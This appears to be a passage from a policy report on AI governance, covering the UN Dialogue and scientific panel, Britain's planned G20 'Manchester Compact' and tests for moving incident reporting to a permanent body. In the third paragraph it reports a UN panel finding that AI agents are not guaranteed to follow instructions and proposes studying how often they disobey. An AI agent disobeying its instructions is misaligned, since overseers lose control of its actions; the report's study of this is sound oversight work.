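The UN could give an informal group's work a wider audience and more legitimacy. As of early 2026, 118 countries took part in none of the main international efforts on AI governance (Camelli and de Mooij, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). If a dozen governments had used an incident reporting form for a year, they could present it at the UN in New York with a short account of what went wrong and invite others to adopt it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*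 (2026) describes a similar plan, in which small coalitions develop common methods and the UN connects them. Costa Rica has suggested that governments agree by 2027 on the minimum they need to make their systems compatible, including shared terms and incident reports that other countries can use.

The Dialogue could not take over the follow-up. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a forum for discussion, not negotiation, that meets for two days a year and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. They still hope it will produce a detailed roadmap, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. (Norway, one of the Call's conveners, paid for their paper.) Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session. A group that handed its register to the Dialogue in May 2027 might therefore have nobody to ask about it a year later.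 Chatham House says a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue but could give it less priority.

The scientific panel has a three-year term and could make good use of an informal group's data. In its first report, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, according to UN News (2026). Fifty incident reports written to the same standard would help it study how often and why agents disobey. The panel is also planning a brief on how well different governance instruments work, and a register of kept and broken promises would be an obvious source for it.

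The panel's co-chairs have declined to recommend policies because they think this would politicise its evidence. The panel would have even more trouble telling France or Singapore that they had broken a promise. It also needs a better link to the diplomats. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, warn that scientists and diplomats are working separately. They want a formal channel between the two before May.

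### Britain's G20 presidency and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that he wanted the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the presidency. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims:

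- People keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public benefits from AI, for example in science and medicine.

The UK AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. The Compact's form is still unclear. Some British officials envisage two stages, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. In the first stage, companies would largely oversee their own compliance with the standards. The second would be a formal global agreement, which would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

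The G20 would be a better place than the UN Dialogue to seek a decision by heads of government. The United States and China are both members, and Britain has already signed the Paris Declaration. The group behind that declaration could give British officials a text with the vague words defined, a tested form and an account of which promises proved difficult. It would have to do this soon, because sherpas usually settle the outline of a summit agreement between December and March, as Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico.

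Burnham himself has said the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Paris signatories could therefore start work on the incident form while the G20 negotiates.

The G20 cannot inspect laboratories or require anyone to report, and it has no staff to follow up on the Compact after the presidency moves on. However, Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, examined 71 official documents and found that successive presidencies had built on earlier language about AI, including the group's non-binding principles of 2019. That continuity could keep the Compact's wording in later G20 documents, but someone else would have to check what governments had done to carry it out.

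Britain could use its G20 presidency to create a permanent body to follow up AI safety commitments. At the London summit of April 2009, chaired by Gordon Brown, G20 leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. The Forum was a loose group of finance officials that the G7 had started. The leaders gave the new Board more members and a stronger mandate, and its small secretariat stayed in Basel. They did this during a financial crisis and with American support. If the United States does not support a similar body for AI, Britain could invite willing governments to set one up outside the G20.

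### Tests for handing over

An informal group should give a task to a permanent body when it can show that the task has outgrown it. Its members could check the following once a year:

- Do they disagree about facts that only an inspection could settle? Better test methods can settle some disputes, but if a company will not let anyone see the model, the members need someone with a right of access.
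- Do the same governments fail to report after a reminder, an offer of help and a second deadline? A legal duty might then make a difference, provided that those governments would accept one.
- Has the text settled? A form that has survived two rounds of reports with only small changes is ready for a treaty annex or an agency's rulebook. If officials are still rewriting it every few months, a formal procedure will slow them down.
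- Would the work stop if the convener lost an election or cut its budget? A small shared secretariat may be enough to solve this, without any new powers.
- Does the new home have a mandate, staff and money for at least three years? The UN Dialogue does not have these yet, and neither does the G20.
- Who could block decisions there? An AI group should avoid giving a veto to a government that opposes the task, as happened with Iran when nuclear security declarations moved to the IAEA.

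Whether a group needs a permanent body depends on the task. Incident reporting could probably move to one first, because many governments want it and a shared database needs permanent staff. Verification should wait for a body that has access to the developers. Emergency calls between ministers may never need to move, since an informal group can arrange one in an afternoon. When any task moves, the group should keep its own register running until the new body has completed one full round of reports.
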